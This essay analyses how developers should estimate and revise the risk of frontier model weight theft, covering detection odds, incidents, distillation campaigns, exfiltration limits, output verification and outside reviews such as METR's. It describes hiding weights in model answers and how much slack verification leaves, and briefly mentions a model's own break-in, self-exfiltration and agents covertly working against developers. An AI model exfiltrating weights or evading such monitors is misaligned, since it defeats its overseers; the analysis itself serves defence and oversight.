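The clean record lowers the estimated risk by less than one percentage point if detection is poor, but by almost nine-tenths if detection is good. A developer that cites its clean record therefore has to show that it would have noticed a theft.

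The value of d is also lower for the public than for the developer, because the public learns of a theft only if the developer notices it and someone discloses it. If a developer would notice half of all thefts and disclose 60% of those, d is 50% for the developer and 30% for the public. With the same 10% prior, the developer can put the chance of a hidden theft at 5.3%, but the public should put it at 7.2%.

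A record with no reported thefts is fairly good evidence against theft by criminals but very poor evidence against theft by a state. Criminals who steal data often announce it because they want a ransom or a buyer, whereas a state gains by keeping quiet. In an invented example, the prior chance of theft is 5% for each, and d is 90% for criminals and 10% for a state. If nobody has reported a theft, the chance falls to about 0.5% for criminals but only to 4.5% for a state.

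RAND's experts said that most intrusions by the best attackers last for years before anyone discovers them, so d is low for a recent period and higher for an older one. A developer can therefore be more confident that nobody stole its 2023 model than that nobody stole the one it finished last month, which a thief would want more.

The absence of known thefts is weaker evidence of low risk when detection is poor. Suppose an observer thinks two estimates of the yearly chance of theft, 2% and 20%, are equally likely to be right. After five years without a known theft, the observer should still give the 20% estimate a 48% chance of being right if 10% of thefts are detected, but only 29% if 90% are.

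Staged thefts are probably the best available way to estimate d, the chance that a developer would notice a theft. If the developer's testers tried to copy the weights ten times and its security staff noticed nine of the attempts, a record with no detected thefts would be much stronger evidence that none had occurred. The testers may be easier to catch than a state agency, so even this result would mostly apply to less capable thieves.

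### What has come to light since December 2025

There has been a new incident since Bengio and colleagues wrote. Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, detected a break-in on 6 October 2026. Someone had used internal credentials to get into a limited number of customer accounts. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that Fireworks had found no evidence of access to models, training data or queries.

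Fireworks updated its account on 9 November, 34 days after it detected the break-in. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the investigation had found the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for some accounts. According to Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information*, the updated bulletin said the attackers had compromised some customers' model weights and datasets.

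The first statement may have been true when Fireworks made it, because a few days of searching can miss evidence of a theft. In the formula, d was low in October and higher in November. A developer that says it has "no evidence" of theft should therefore say how long and how thoroughly it has looked.

It is unclear whether the attackers stole complete weights. "Compromised" may mean that they copied the weights or only that they could have, and "incomplete models" could mean unfinished training runs or parts of files. The harm was probably small compared with the theft of a frontier model. Fireworks specialises in running models with public weights, so much of what its customers store there is likely to be adapted versions of models anyone can download.

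The case is more useful as evidence about how thieves reach weights. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that investigators attributed the first breach to a well-known, financially motivated criminal group. In a second breach, attackers broke into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and on 24 October they used it to reach those machines and run their own program. RAND's experts had estimated that crime syndicates would have a 60–80% chance of success with attacks through a supplier against an average technology company. Fireworks is only one case, but it is consistent with that estimate.

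It also had a precedent in 2024, when researchers from the security firm Wiz broke into three AI hosting services, Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core, to test their security. They uploaded malicious models, escaped the software barriers that separate customers, and reached other customers' confidential models (TechTarget, *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers*, 2024). The three companies fixed the flaws. The researchers had shown that theft was possible, although none was known at the time.

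OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists the losses as a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, not secret weights. As of late November 2026, none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind seems to have publicly confirmed a theft of its own weights. The statement by Bengio and colleagues therefore still appears to hold for the leading developers, but the Fireworks case makes it harder to say that nobody steals weights.

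### Attackers' ability

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks by giving them hacking tasks, whose length it measures by the time a human expert would need. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the tasks that models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months, or growing by a factor of about 2.8 per year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, put the newest models ahead of that trend.

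These tests measure what a model can do, but a thief must get hold of the model and get past its safeguards to use that ability. The hacking tasks also lack the staff who watch a data centre and may respond to an attack. The trend is therefore good evidence that attackers' tools are improving, but it can't be converted directly into a chance of theft.

Evidence from real attacks helps to fill this gap. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters used a single stolen developer token to gain full control of a victim's cloud environment in about three hours. The same criminal network took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. Frontier models take up terabytes, and some criminals can evidently copy that much data when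 the victim doesn't limit outgoing traffic tightly enough.

Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers". If that is right, less-resourced attackers have already begun to grow more powerful, as Nevo expected they would.

In October 2026 the number of attacks rose sharply. Reuters surveyed 16 companies that respond to cyberattacks, supply technology or sell insurance. Most reported large increases in breaches, many between 30% and 100%, according to The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026). The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton logged 27% more incidents than a year earlier, and Kroll logged 72% more. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #84* describes a criminal who used AI agents to break into more than 100 companies.

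The survey has some weaknesses as evidence about weight theft. Companies that sell protection benefit from alarm, and their customers are mostly ordinary businesses. Some of the companies compared October with the previous year, while others compared it with the rest of 2026. A breach count can double because attackers have become better or because they are trying twice as often, and each explanation changes a different estimate in a rating.

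Even a modest gain in attackers' ability can matter to a developer that relies on layers of defence. If AI tools raise an attacker's chance against each independent layer from 50% to 60%, the chance of getting through four layers rises from about 6% to 13%, and through eight layers from 0.4% to 1.7%. The eight-layer system is still much safer, but its risk has more than quadrupled, while the four-layer system's has roughly doubled. A developer with strong defences therefore shouldn't assume that a general rise in attackers' ability affects only its weaker rivals.

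Defenders use the same AI tools as attackers. In October Microsoft issued its largest software update so far, covering more than 1,400 flaws, and the Center for AI Safety writes that many of them were apparently found with the help of Claude. Thieves can't use a flaw that a company has already fixed. Evidence that these tools are becoming more capable should raise a theft rating unless the developer can show that it finds and fixes its own flaws fast enough to keep up.

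### Motive

A thief has to want the weights enough to accept the cost and risk of taking them. The best public evidence about motive is that companies distil their rivals' models without permission.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, as reported in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. In September, Anthropic described further campaigns by seven companies based in China and gave totals for five of them:

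| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, more than | Average per day, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

(The daily averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume that their campaigns ran for all three months.)

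The five totals add up to about 190 million exchanges, roughly twelve times the February figure. Some of the increase may come from better detection, since Anthropic strengthened its distillation classifiers during the year. Anthropic is also a party to the dispute, and outsiders can't fully check its evidence against the companies it names.

Even so, the campaigns are strong evidence that these companies want what Claude can do and will break rules to get it. The companies worked through thousands of fake accounts, often via resellers who used stolen payment cards and API keys. The campaigns don't show that any of the seven has tried to steal weights. Breaking into a data centre is a much more serious step than opening accounts under false names and takes different skills, although a state agency could do it on a company's behalf.

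Anthropic expects that making distillation harder will make weight theft more attractive. Its September report gives one example of how a blocked company responded. Zhipu tried to distil the cyber abilities of Claude Fable 5, gave up when the safeguards made the results worse, and switched to distilling the older Opus 4.6 and another American developer's leading model because it thought their safeguards were weaker. As far as anyone knows, it did not try to steal weights instead.

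Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public can't use. This is weak evidence that theft is unlikely, because a company can't distil a model it can't query. A company that wants one of these models has to be invited to use it, find an insider or steal the weights.

The trade in stolen access is the relevant evidence for rating the threat from criminals. Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for building or hosting AI applications that reported security incidents between October and early November 2026. In several of these incidents, hackers looked for API keys and ran models at the owner's expense, a practice known as LLMjacking. Wiz followed two of the stolen keys. According to Infobae, the thieves tested both within 30 minutes. One key later carried about 800,000 calls in 30 hours, and the other about 1.7 million in 13 hours. Together, the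 charges came to more than $100,000 at list prices. Greig reports that Google's investigators have seen losses of up to $1 million at single organisations.

So there are already buyers for unauthorised access to models, and a syndicate that stole weights might be able to sell to them. This weakens Google DeepMind's argument that a model which mainly helps poorly resourced people needs little protection because such people can't steal it. But criminals can make money from the same market more easily with stolen keys, which work at once on the developer's own hardware, whereas stolen weights are useless until somebody pays for machines to run them. The evidence should therefore raise estimates of what access is worth to criminals more than it raises the estimated chance that they will try to steal weights.

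### How long it takes to copy the weights

Protection is the estimate a developer can change most directly, for example by limiting the rate of outgoing data. The effect of such a limit is easy to calculate. At one megabyte a second, copying two terabytes of model weights takes about 23 days.

The delay matters because it gives the developer time to notice. Suppose that the security staff have a 10% chance each day of spotting a transfer in progress:

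| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send 2 terabytes | Chance that staff notice in time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabytes a second | 5.6 hours | 2% |
| 10 megabytes a second | 2.3 days | 22% |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 91% |

The staff are equally alert in all three cases, but they have about a hundred times as long to respond on the slowest connection as on the fastest. A rating should therefore improve when a developer lowers the limit, provided somebody is watching the traffic and will act on an alarm.

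Such figures can also mislead. If the limit applies to each connection and a thief controls ten, the 23 days shrink to 2.3. A network limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying out a storage drive. Advances in model compression shorten such estimates too, so a developer has to revisit them from time to time even if its own systems stay the same.

### Checking the answers a model sends out

One megabyte a second is 86 gigabytes a day. A company that serves customers over the internet may need to send several times that much in ordinary answers, so it can't limit those servers that tightly. A thief who controls one of these servers could try to hide pieces of the weights in the answers.

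*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence against smuggling out weights by hiding them in a model's answers. A model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Anyone who has the model, the user's request and the seed can repeat the calculation and should get almost the same answer. Someone who hides data in the answer has to change some of the tokens, and comparing the two answers reveals the changes.

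In the proposed system, a separate and better-protected server repeats the calculation. Its results never match the original exactly, because different hardware and software round numbers slightly differently. The researchers therefore estimate how likely each token is to have come from an honest run, given these small variations, and flag the tokens that are too unlikely. Checking takes less computing time than generating the answer did, because the second server can process the whole text at once instead of one token at a time.

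A thief can still hide a little data within the range of normal variation. Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters (individual weights) and found that, for the largest, it left less than 0.5% of the traffic usable for smuggling. If a company sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, a thief who could have smuggled out a one-terabyte model in about a day would be limited to less than five gigabytes a day and would need more than 200 days.

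Rescorla estimates that the best public Chinese models are six months to a year behind the leading secret ones, so by the end of a 200-day theft, the stolen model might have lost much of its lead. But the length of the theft depends on the company's traffic. If traffic grew tenfold, the same 0.5% would amount to 50 gigabytes a day and the theft would take 20 days. A developer that relied on this method would have to recalculate as its traffic grew.

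The false-alarm rate also matters in practice. The paper's abstract puts it below 1%, while its list of contributions gives 0.01%. Out of a million honest items checked, the first figure would mean up to 10,000 false alarms and the second would mean 100, which a security team could perhaps investigate.

The method covers only one route of theft. It doesn't stop a thief who copies the weights from a research server, and it assumes that the thief doesn't also control the server that does the checking. It was tested on models much smaller than frontier ones. One of the researchers works at Anthropic, but the method should improve a developer's rating only after that developer has deployed and tested it on its own systems, which is close to the standard NIST sets for calling a weakness "very low".

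### Detection and harm

New evidence can also change d. The Fireworks case lowers it for hosting companies, since Fireworks took a month to learn that the breach had affected models. Notion, one of its customers, first heard of an incident on 2 November and learned four days later that someone might have accessed its data. Anthropic's record also calls for caution, because the company took about seven months to find a break-in by one of its own models and learned of the contractors' stolen API key from an outsider.

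Attackers are also getting better at hiding. Anthropic describes a group, which it links to Russian espionage, that used AI agents to monitor whether security products recognised its malicious software and, when they did, to rewrite it until they no longer detected it. A developer whose monitoring relies on recognising known attack tools should therefore lower its estimate of d, even if it has never been a target. Monitoring for unusual volumes of outgoing data should be less affected, because a thief still has to move the weights.

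The main evidence about the harm from a theft is the developer's own tests of its models and the abilities of the models that are public at the time. AISI's measurements also count, because a stolen model that can carry out long cyberattacks is more dangerous. As models get better at such attacks, both the chance of a theft and the damage from one rise. If each rises by half, the expected harm becomes 2.25 times as large.

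Distillation makes it harder to estimate how much harm a theft would add. Anthropic found in its own research that a model distilled from a frontier model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even if the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. If rivals have already gained such abilities this way, a theft would add less harm, but only because the world has become more dangerous.

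### When a developer has to look again

Evidence changes a rating only if someone reconsiders it, and developers' policies partly determine when that happens. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has called for a Risk Report every three to six months. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework provides for a review of the framework itself at least once a year. In the first version of its framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power, which takes better algorithms into account, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

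These schedules follow either the calendar or the model. A schedule based on the model works well for harm, which grows with the model's ability, but it can miss changes in the thieves. October's surge in attacks came between two of Anthropic's reports and was unrelated to how much computing power anyone had used for training. A developer could also list events that would make it re-rate theft immediately, such as a staged theft that its staff failed to notice or a confirmed theft from one of its suppliers.

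The law adds other triggers. Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must set a "Security Goal" that specifies which threat actors their protections should stop. The goal must cover insiders and non-state outside attackers, and take into account the current and expected abilities of the developer's models. A signatory whose next model will be much more capable therefore has to reconsider the goal, even if no one has attacked.

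The Code also lists "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" among serious cybersecurity breaches. A signatory must send the EU's AI Office a first report on such a breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. It must also update its report on a model when it has reason to believe that its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. The security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. RAND and Google DeepMind use the same reasoning about harm.

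California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they protect "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". They must review the framework at least once a year and, if they make a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The justification is the most useful part when a developer narrows the list of thieves it promises to stop.

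SB 53 is much weaker on theft itself. Developers have to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, but unauthorised access to weights or their exfiltration counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign agency copied a model's weights and nobody had yet been harmed, a signatory of the European code would have to report the theft within five days of becoming aware of it, but this part of the Californian law would not require a report.

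Both deadlines start only when the developer knows about the incident. A company with poor monitoring will file fewer reports than a careful one that suffers the same thefts. Like everyone else, regulators need an estimate of d before they can treat an absence of reports as good news.

The table below sorts the evidence by the estimate it should change. "Up" means a higher risk.

| Evidence | Estimate it changes | Direction |
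|---|---|---|
| No known theft, detection untested | Chance of a past theft | Slightly down |
| No known theft, and staff notice most staged thefts | Chance of a past theft | Down, mainly for lesser thieves |
| AI models complete longer hacking tasks | Attackers' ability, and harm if stolen | Up |
| More breaches at ordinary companies | Attackers' ability or number of attempts | Up, by an unknown amount |
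| Large distillation campaigns | Motive of rival companies | Up, but less while distillation stays cheap |
| A market for stolen access to models | Motive of criminals | Up a little |
| Weights compromised at Fireworks | Protection and detection at hosting companies | Up for developers that rely on such companies |
| Malicious software that AI agents rewrite to avoid detection | Chance of noticing | Up |
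| Lower limits on outgoing data | Protection, and chance of noticing | Down |
| Better compression of models | Protection | Up |
| Output verification as published research | None yet | No change |
| Output verification tested on the developer's own servers | Protection, and chance of noticing | Down |
| A more dangerous model | Harm if stolen | Up |
| An equally capable model with public weights | Harm if stolen | Down for that theft, though not for the world |
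| A policy that covers fewer kinds of thief | None | No change |

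## How outsiders check the ratings

Much of the evidence that ought to change a theft rating never leaves the developer. Only the company knows how many people can reach the weights, how many copies exist and how often its staff notice a staged theft. Outsiders have four ways to check what it claims:

| Kind of check | What the checker sees | What it can establish about theft |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard of published policies | The company's promises | Whether the company names the thieves it will stop and the measures it will use |
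| Criticism from public documents | Policies, risk reports and news of incidents | Whether the claims fit one another and the known events |
| Review with confidential access | Some internal documents, and answers from staff | Whether the evidence supports the rating |
| Audit or government inspection | Systems, logs and test results, if the terms allow | Whether the controls work |

### Scoring the promises

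*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria. The researchers, from the organisation SaferAI, drew the criteria from how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% on one it meets to the highest possible standard. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

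Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. The researchers deliberately chose demanding criteria and accept that low scores may be natural in such a young industry. But a company that matched the best of the twelve companies on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could promise much more than they do.

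Several of the criteria bear on weight security:

| Criterion | Highest score | Other scores |
|---|---|---|
| States what security should achieve at each level of capability | G42, 90% | Google DeepMind and Meta 75%, OpenAI 10% |
| Security measures as a whole | Amazon, 74% | Microsoft 49%, Anthropic and OpenAI 40%, Meta 10%, xAI and Naver 0% |
| Gives evidence that the measures are sufficient | Amazon, 50% | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind 25%, the other eight 10% or less |
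| Has outsiders verify that the measures are sufficient | Anthropic and OpenAI, 25% | The other ten lower |
| Monitors outside changes, such as attackers' abilities | Google DeepMind, 50% | Meta 25%, the other ten 10% or less |

Meta sets out how strictly it will restrict access at each level of danger but describes few concrete measures. OpenAI describes measures for its High models but doesn't define how much protection would be enough. A reader needs both the measures and the required level of protection to judge a theft rating, because a list of security measures means little without some idea of the attackers they are meant to stop.

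The criterion on outside changes is especially relevant to revising the ratings. By this study's scores, ten of the twelve frameworks include little or nothing about watching for more capable thieves.

This kind of scorecard can't establish whether a company keeps its promises. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. A score can also understate a company's security, since the company could harden every server it owns without gaining a point.

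G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, shows how a bold promise can earn a high score. At the second-lowest of its four security levels, it aims to make it "highly unlikely" that any malicious organisation, including a state-sponsored one, could get the weights. RAND doubted in 2024 that standard practice could achieve this. Either G42 has exceptional defences or it has promised something it can't deliver, and its score would be 90% in both cases. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework.

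The study scored Anthropic's policy as it stood in May 2025, so the marks don't reflect the February 2026 rewrite, which dropped the lists of required controls. xAI's policy weakened while the study was under way. In February 2025 the company committed to outside testing of its safeguards, but by August it had replaced this with a statement that it "may" show vetted testers unredacted versions of its publications. The researchers accept that a company may change its wording without changing its practice, but they object that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders can't tell whether a company revised its policy because it learned something or because it was retreating from its commitments.

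### How the policies word their security

In the December 2025 edition of its comparison of twelve safety policies, METR found commitments on weight security in all but Naver's. The wording varies widely. For its most dangerous models, Meta limits access to a small number of experts and promises protection only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". Microsoft wants its high-risk models protected against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats", which is close to RAND's SL3. For critical models, it expects to need hardened workstations and physical limits on bandwidth, but it thinks security practices still have to mature. Amazon describes its current practices in detail, including the encryption standard, but the passages METR quotes don't specify which class of thief these practices are meant to stop. xAI claims that its standards already prevent theft by "a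 motivated non-state actor", but doesn't explain how.

xAI's claim is easy to understand and almost impossible to check from outside. Amazon's is the reverse, since an auditor could confirm the encryption without learning which thieves it would stop. Meta's wording leaves the company to judge what is commercially practicable, so an outsider would struggle to show that it had broken its promise.

The best-known scorecard covers theft in even less detail. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing, but has no separate grade for weight security. The institute also surveys the companies, but none of the four section titles in the full report mentions security. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*, the grades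 are based on public data and on information from the companies.

Weight security probably counts towards the safety frameworks grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. Since the December 2025 edition, Anthropic's grade for frameworks has risen from C+ to B-, Google DeepMind's has fallen from C+ to C, and OpenAI's has stayed at C+. Readers can't tell from these changes whether the weights have become safer. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the index's reviewers accused four developers, including Anthropic, of weakening or dropping earlier promises to pause development. Anthropic's grade still rose, presumably because other changes outweighed that one. Improvements elsewhere could hide a decline in weight security in the same way.

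Scorecards can also give the same company different scores. Stelling and colleagues give Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 21%, while another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gives them 20% and 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on written commitments, whereas other scorecards also count research and published model documentation. A company's rank therefore depends as much on the criteria as on the company.

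### One "very low" rating, examined from inside

In March 2026 METR (2026) used an unredacted report to review Anthropic's case on sabotage. In May it published two versions of its findings on another rating, Anthropic's February judgement that the risk from automated research was "very low". *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* does not cover theft, but it shows what can lie behind such a label.

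Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research because it could not easily replace the company's entry-level researchers, and that other fields were unlikely to be more exposed. The model had done so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests that they no longer set a useful upper limit on its abilities, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

The most important question in the survey was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, Opus 4.6 could do an entry-level researcher's job. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which applied equally to an employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 49%. Anthropic would therefore have received sixteen reassuring answers even if all sixteen employees had thought the chance was 30%.

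METR also objected to the survey's framing. Employees were told in the survey that it was a main input for "ruling out or in" the next safety level. The crucial question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Both could nudge employees towards understating the model's abilities.

Five of the sixteen participants at first chose a different answer. Anthropic followed up with those five but not the other eleven, which could only move the result in one direction. METR saw summaries of the conversations and found no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic still reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

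METR treated the small sample as a lesser problem. Still, if 16 people picked at random all give the same answer, up to 17% of their colleagues could disagree with them (at the usual 95% confidence level). A larger survey would reduce that uncertainty but not fix the main problem, which is that an answer of "under 50%" doesn't establish that the chance was very low, however many people give it.

The argument also had a gap, because ruling out full automation didn't rule out the danger. A model that ran all the experiments while people chose the research direction could still speed up AI progress enormously without fully automating research.

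METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It accepted "very low" because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field since its release, and because METR's own tests had found the model incapable of such work in key areas.

Anthropic responded by sharing more private evidence, which METR found meaningful but not sufficient on its own. METR also expected the company to correct the public text by disclosing the missing answer and restoring the word "modest" to the description of the improvements. The second version of the review omits those two criticisms but keeps the ones about the answer scale, the framing and the sample. Anthropic's August report reportedly rates the same risk "low", but that could be due to more capable models as easily as to METR's criticism.

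### Would a theft rating survive the same test?

For each claim, METR asks whether the company has explained its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR itself agrees. Anthropic's February rating of the weight-theft threat would do poorly on all three questions.

The report describes ten controls but not how they performed in simulated attacks. Its wording is also less precise than the survey's answer scale. The survey's "under 50%" rules out the upper half of the range, but the report's "very challenging for the majority of attackers" doesn't rule out any of it. Nearly all the judgements come from the company that built the defences.

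The third test would be the hardest because outsiders can't test the servers that hold the weights. METR could agree with the rating for automated research because it had tested the model itself and could see how the public was using it. For weight theft, outsiders' main independent evidence is the lack of known thefts, which is weak evidence about theft by states. A reviewer might therefore find the evidence for the rating inadequate and have no independent grounds for agreeing with it.

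Anthropic may have better evidence for its "very low" rating than it publishes. A reviewer could ask for the results of staged thefts, a list of every place where the weights are stored, the number of people with access, and every exception to the limit on outgoing data. If that evidence were strong, the rating might well be justified.

A staff survey could also help if the company learned from METR's criticisms. METR recommends neutral wording, more respondents and an option such as "Very unlikely" for chances below 1%. The company might ask engineers with access, who are best placed to answer, how likely it is that they could copy the weights unnoticed within six months. Their answers would be useful to a thief, so the company should probably share them only with a reviewer.

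METR may not be the right reviewer for these ratings, because it has written that it lacks relevant expertise in areas such as cybersecurity. It said this when explaining why it had not looked deeply into whether AI research is a good early warning for other fields. METR can judge whether an argument is coherent, but someone else would have to judge whether a security measure such as a firewall works.

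METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, comes closest to a comparison across companies. It examines AI agents that deliberately cause harm inside a developer. METR asked whether agents would have the means, the motive and the opportunity, questions that apply equally to human thieves. METR gave each company a private report. The companies decided which confidential evidence METR could publish but had no editorial control over the rest.

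The public report also includes a short statement that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. A similar statement from an outsider who had read the redacted passages would make Anthropic's theft rating easier to trust without revealing anything to an attacker.

### Are the companies planning to secure the weights that matter most?

Some of the sharpest criticism draws only on the companies' published plans. Critics argue that developers don't intend to protect their most dangerous future models well enough. The plans mostly stop around SL3 or SL4, even for models that could take over AI research. If a state stole such a model, the developer would lose its lead and the time it might have used to make the model safe before rivals caught up.

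Critics accept that today's models may not need SL5, but they want companies to start preparing for it now. A company that prepares alone may fall behind, so they also want each developer to say what protection it would choose if all its rivals adopted it too, and to admit where competition has made it settle for less.

Secrecy makes this harder to fix because even a company that spent heavily on security would struggle to prove it to its rivals, and each would suspect the others of cutting corners. Verification therefore matters to developers as well as the public, because developers can't hold one another to an agreement that nobody can check.

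"Not planning" slightly overstates the position in late 2026, since people from AI companies are helping to draft a standard for SL5. But that work doesn't commit any developer to meeting it, and it appears that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind haven't published dates for reaching SL5.

The argument also assumes that a thief could use the stolen model quickly. Google DeepMind doubts how much the weights alone are worth, which weakens this assumption. Those doubts apply less to a model that can do the research by itself, which is the kind the critics have in mind.

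*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a similar concern by comparing companies' safeguards. It says that OpenAI and especially Anthropic have decent evidence that their biological classifiers are robust, but that Google DeepMind's report contains almost no information about safeguards. The post considers the companies' current performance a bad sign for harder future tasks, including defending weights against states.

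Outsiders can also find favorable evidence in public documents. *Closing the AI Security Gap* compares Anthropic's ten controls with RAND's benchmarks and finds that one of them, allowing only approved software, belongs to SL4. The limit on outgoing data only partly meets SL4, because Anthropic enforces it in the network and RAND calls for hardware. But the newsletter also lists two lapses from March 2026, when a misconfigured system revealed information about Mythos Preview early and the company accidentally exposed the source code of its Claude Code application. Neither lapse involved weights, but both are evidence about how careful the company is in general, which a list of controls can't show.

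Critics can also notice what a rating leaves out. thezvi finds it odd that Anthropic's August report doesn't include cyberattacks among the main dangers. This omission matters a lot for theft, because a thief might well want Mythos 5 for hacking, but Anthropic's theft rating covers the weights only as a route to known biological and chemical weapons.

### What secrecy can and cannot excuse

Developers reply that publishing more about their security would help the people they are trying to stop. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this reason, along with commercial sensitivity, for keeping some safety information private. The risk of helping attackers is a weak reason for not naming the attackers a company expects to stop, because a capable intelligence agency would hardly rely on the company's own claim.

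Test results are harder to disclose. A company whose staff noticed nine out of ten staged thefts could publish the figure safely and might deter some thieves, but one whose staff noticed only two would be showing thieves that it is an easy target. If only companies with good results published, outsiders could infer that the others had done badly, so any company that is unsure of its results has a reason to oppose publishing them at all.

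An outside reviewer could avoid part of this problem by seeing the results in private and reporting only whether they support the rating. A negative verdict would still attract attention, but the reviewer could withhold it for a fixed period while the company fixed the weakness, as security researchers commonly do when they find a software flaw.

The other reply is that no company can hold off a state without its government's help. *Closing the AI Security Gap* largely agrees. It calls for the US government to contribute expertise and money, and reports no sign at present that the government will compel companies to act. It still recommends that companies start with the models they use internally, some of which have no safeguards or have had extra training in dangerous skills. A thief who took one of those would not have to remove its refusals. The newsletter proposes that such models be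 protected against at least routine state operations, with a timetable and public milestones.

SL5 doesn't exist yet because it requires government help, but a developer could still publish a list of what it can do alone, what it needs from the state and when it expects to finish each part. The list would also give officials something specific to respond to.

### What the evaluators of 2026 could inspect

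On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-level access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR can also tell readers what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether METR thinks the removal was justified.

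This is a clear improvement on the spring, when Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review entirely, though it neither did so nor asked for redactions. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored included a commitment not to interfere with outside findings, and all twelve got 0% on that criterion.

The new terms should let METR read the hidden caveats on Anthropic's ten controls, if the risk assessment teams can read them. METR may not do so, given its limited expertise in cybersecurity. Anthropic is also working with the biosafety organisation SecureBio, which does narrower reviews and needs permission to publish, and with the consultancy Accenture. Accenture has a large security business and would be a more natural choice to test the controls, if its work for Anthropic covers them.

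In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomes the access but objects that six people can't audit a frontier developer. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place in large banks, but Krell points out that bank examiners work in whole teams and follow procedures established over decades.

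Auditors who test only a sample of a company's security controls can easily miss the ones that don't work. Suppose a company has 100 controls, three of which don't work, and auditors test 20 chosen at random. The chance that they miss all three is about 51%, and a thief needs only one of the three. Auditors can improve their odds by starting with the controls that guard the most exposed copies of the weights, but then they depend on the company's list of copies being complete.

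Evaluators also add to the number of insiders. If any of the six can request access to systems that process the weights, they belong to the group that Anthropic doesn't claim its ASL-3 standard will stop. The added risk is small compared with the risk from the company's own workforce, and probably worth taking, but a full theft rating would include it.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Zvi quotes the terms of its November agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Assessors can see model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems as each evaluation requires. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months to examine whether models might covertly work against their developer and whether anyone would notice. Their work could reveal an attempt at self-exfiltration.

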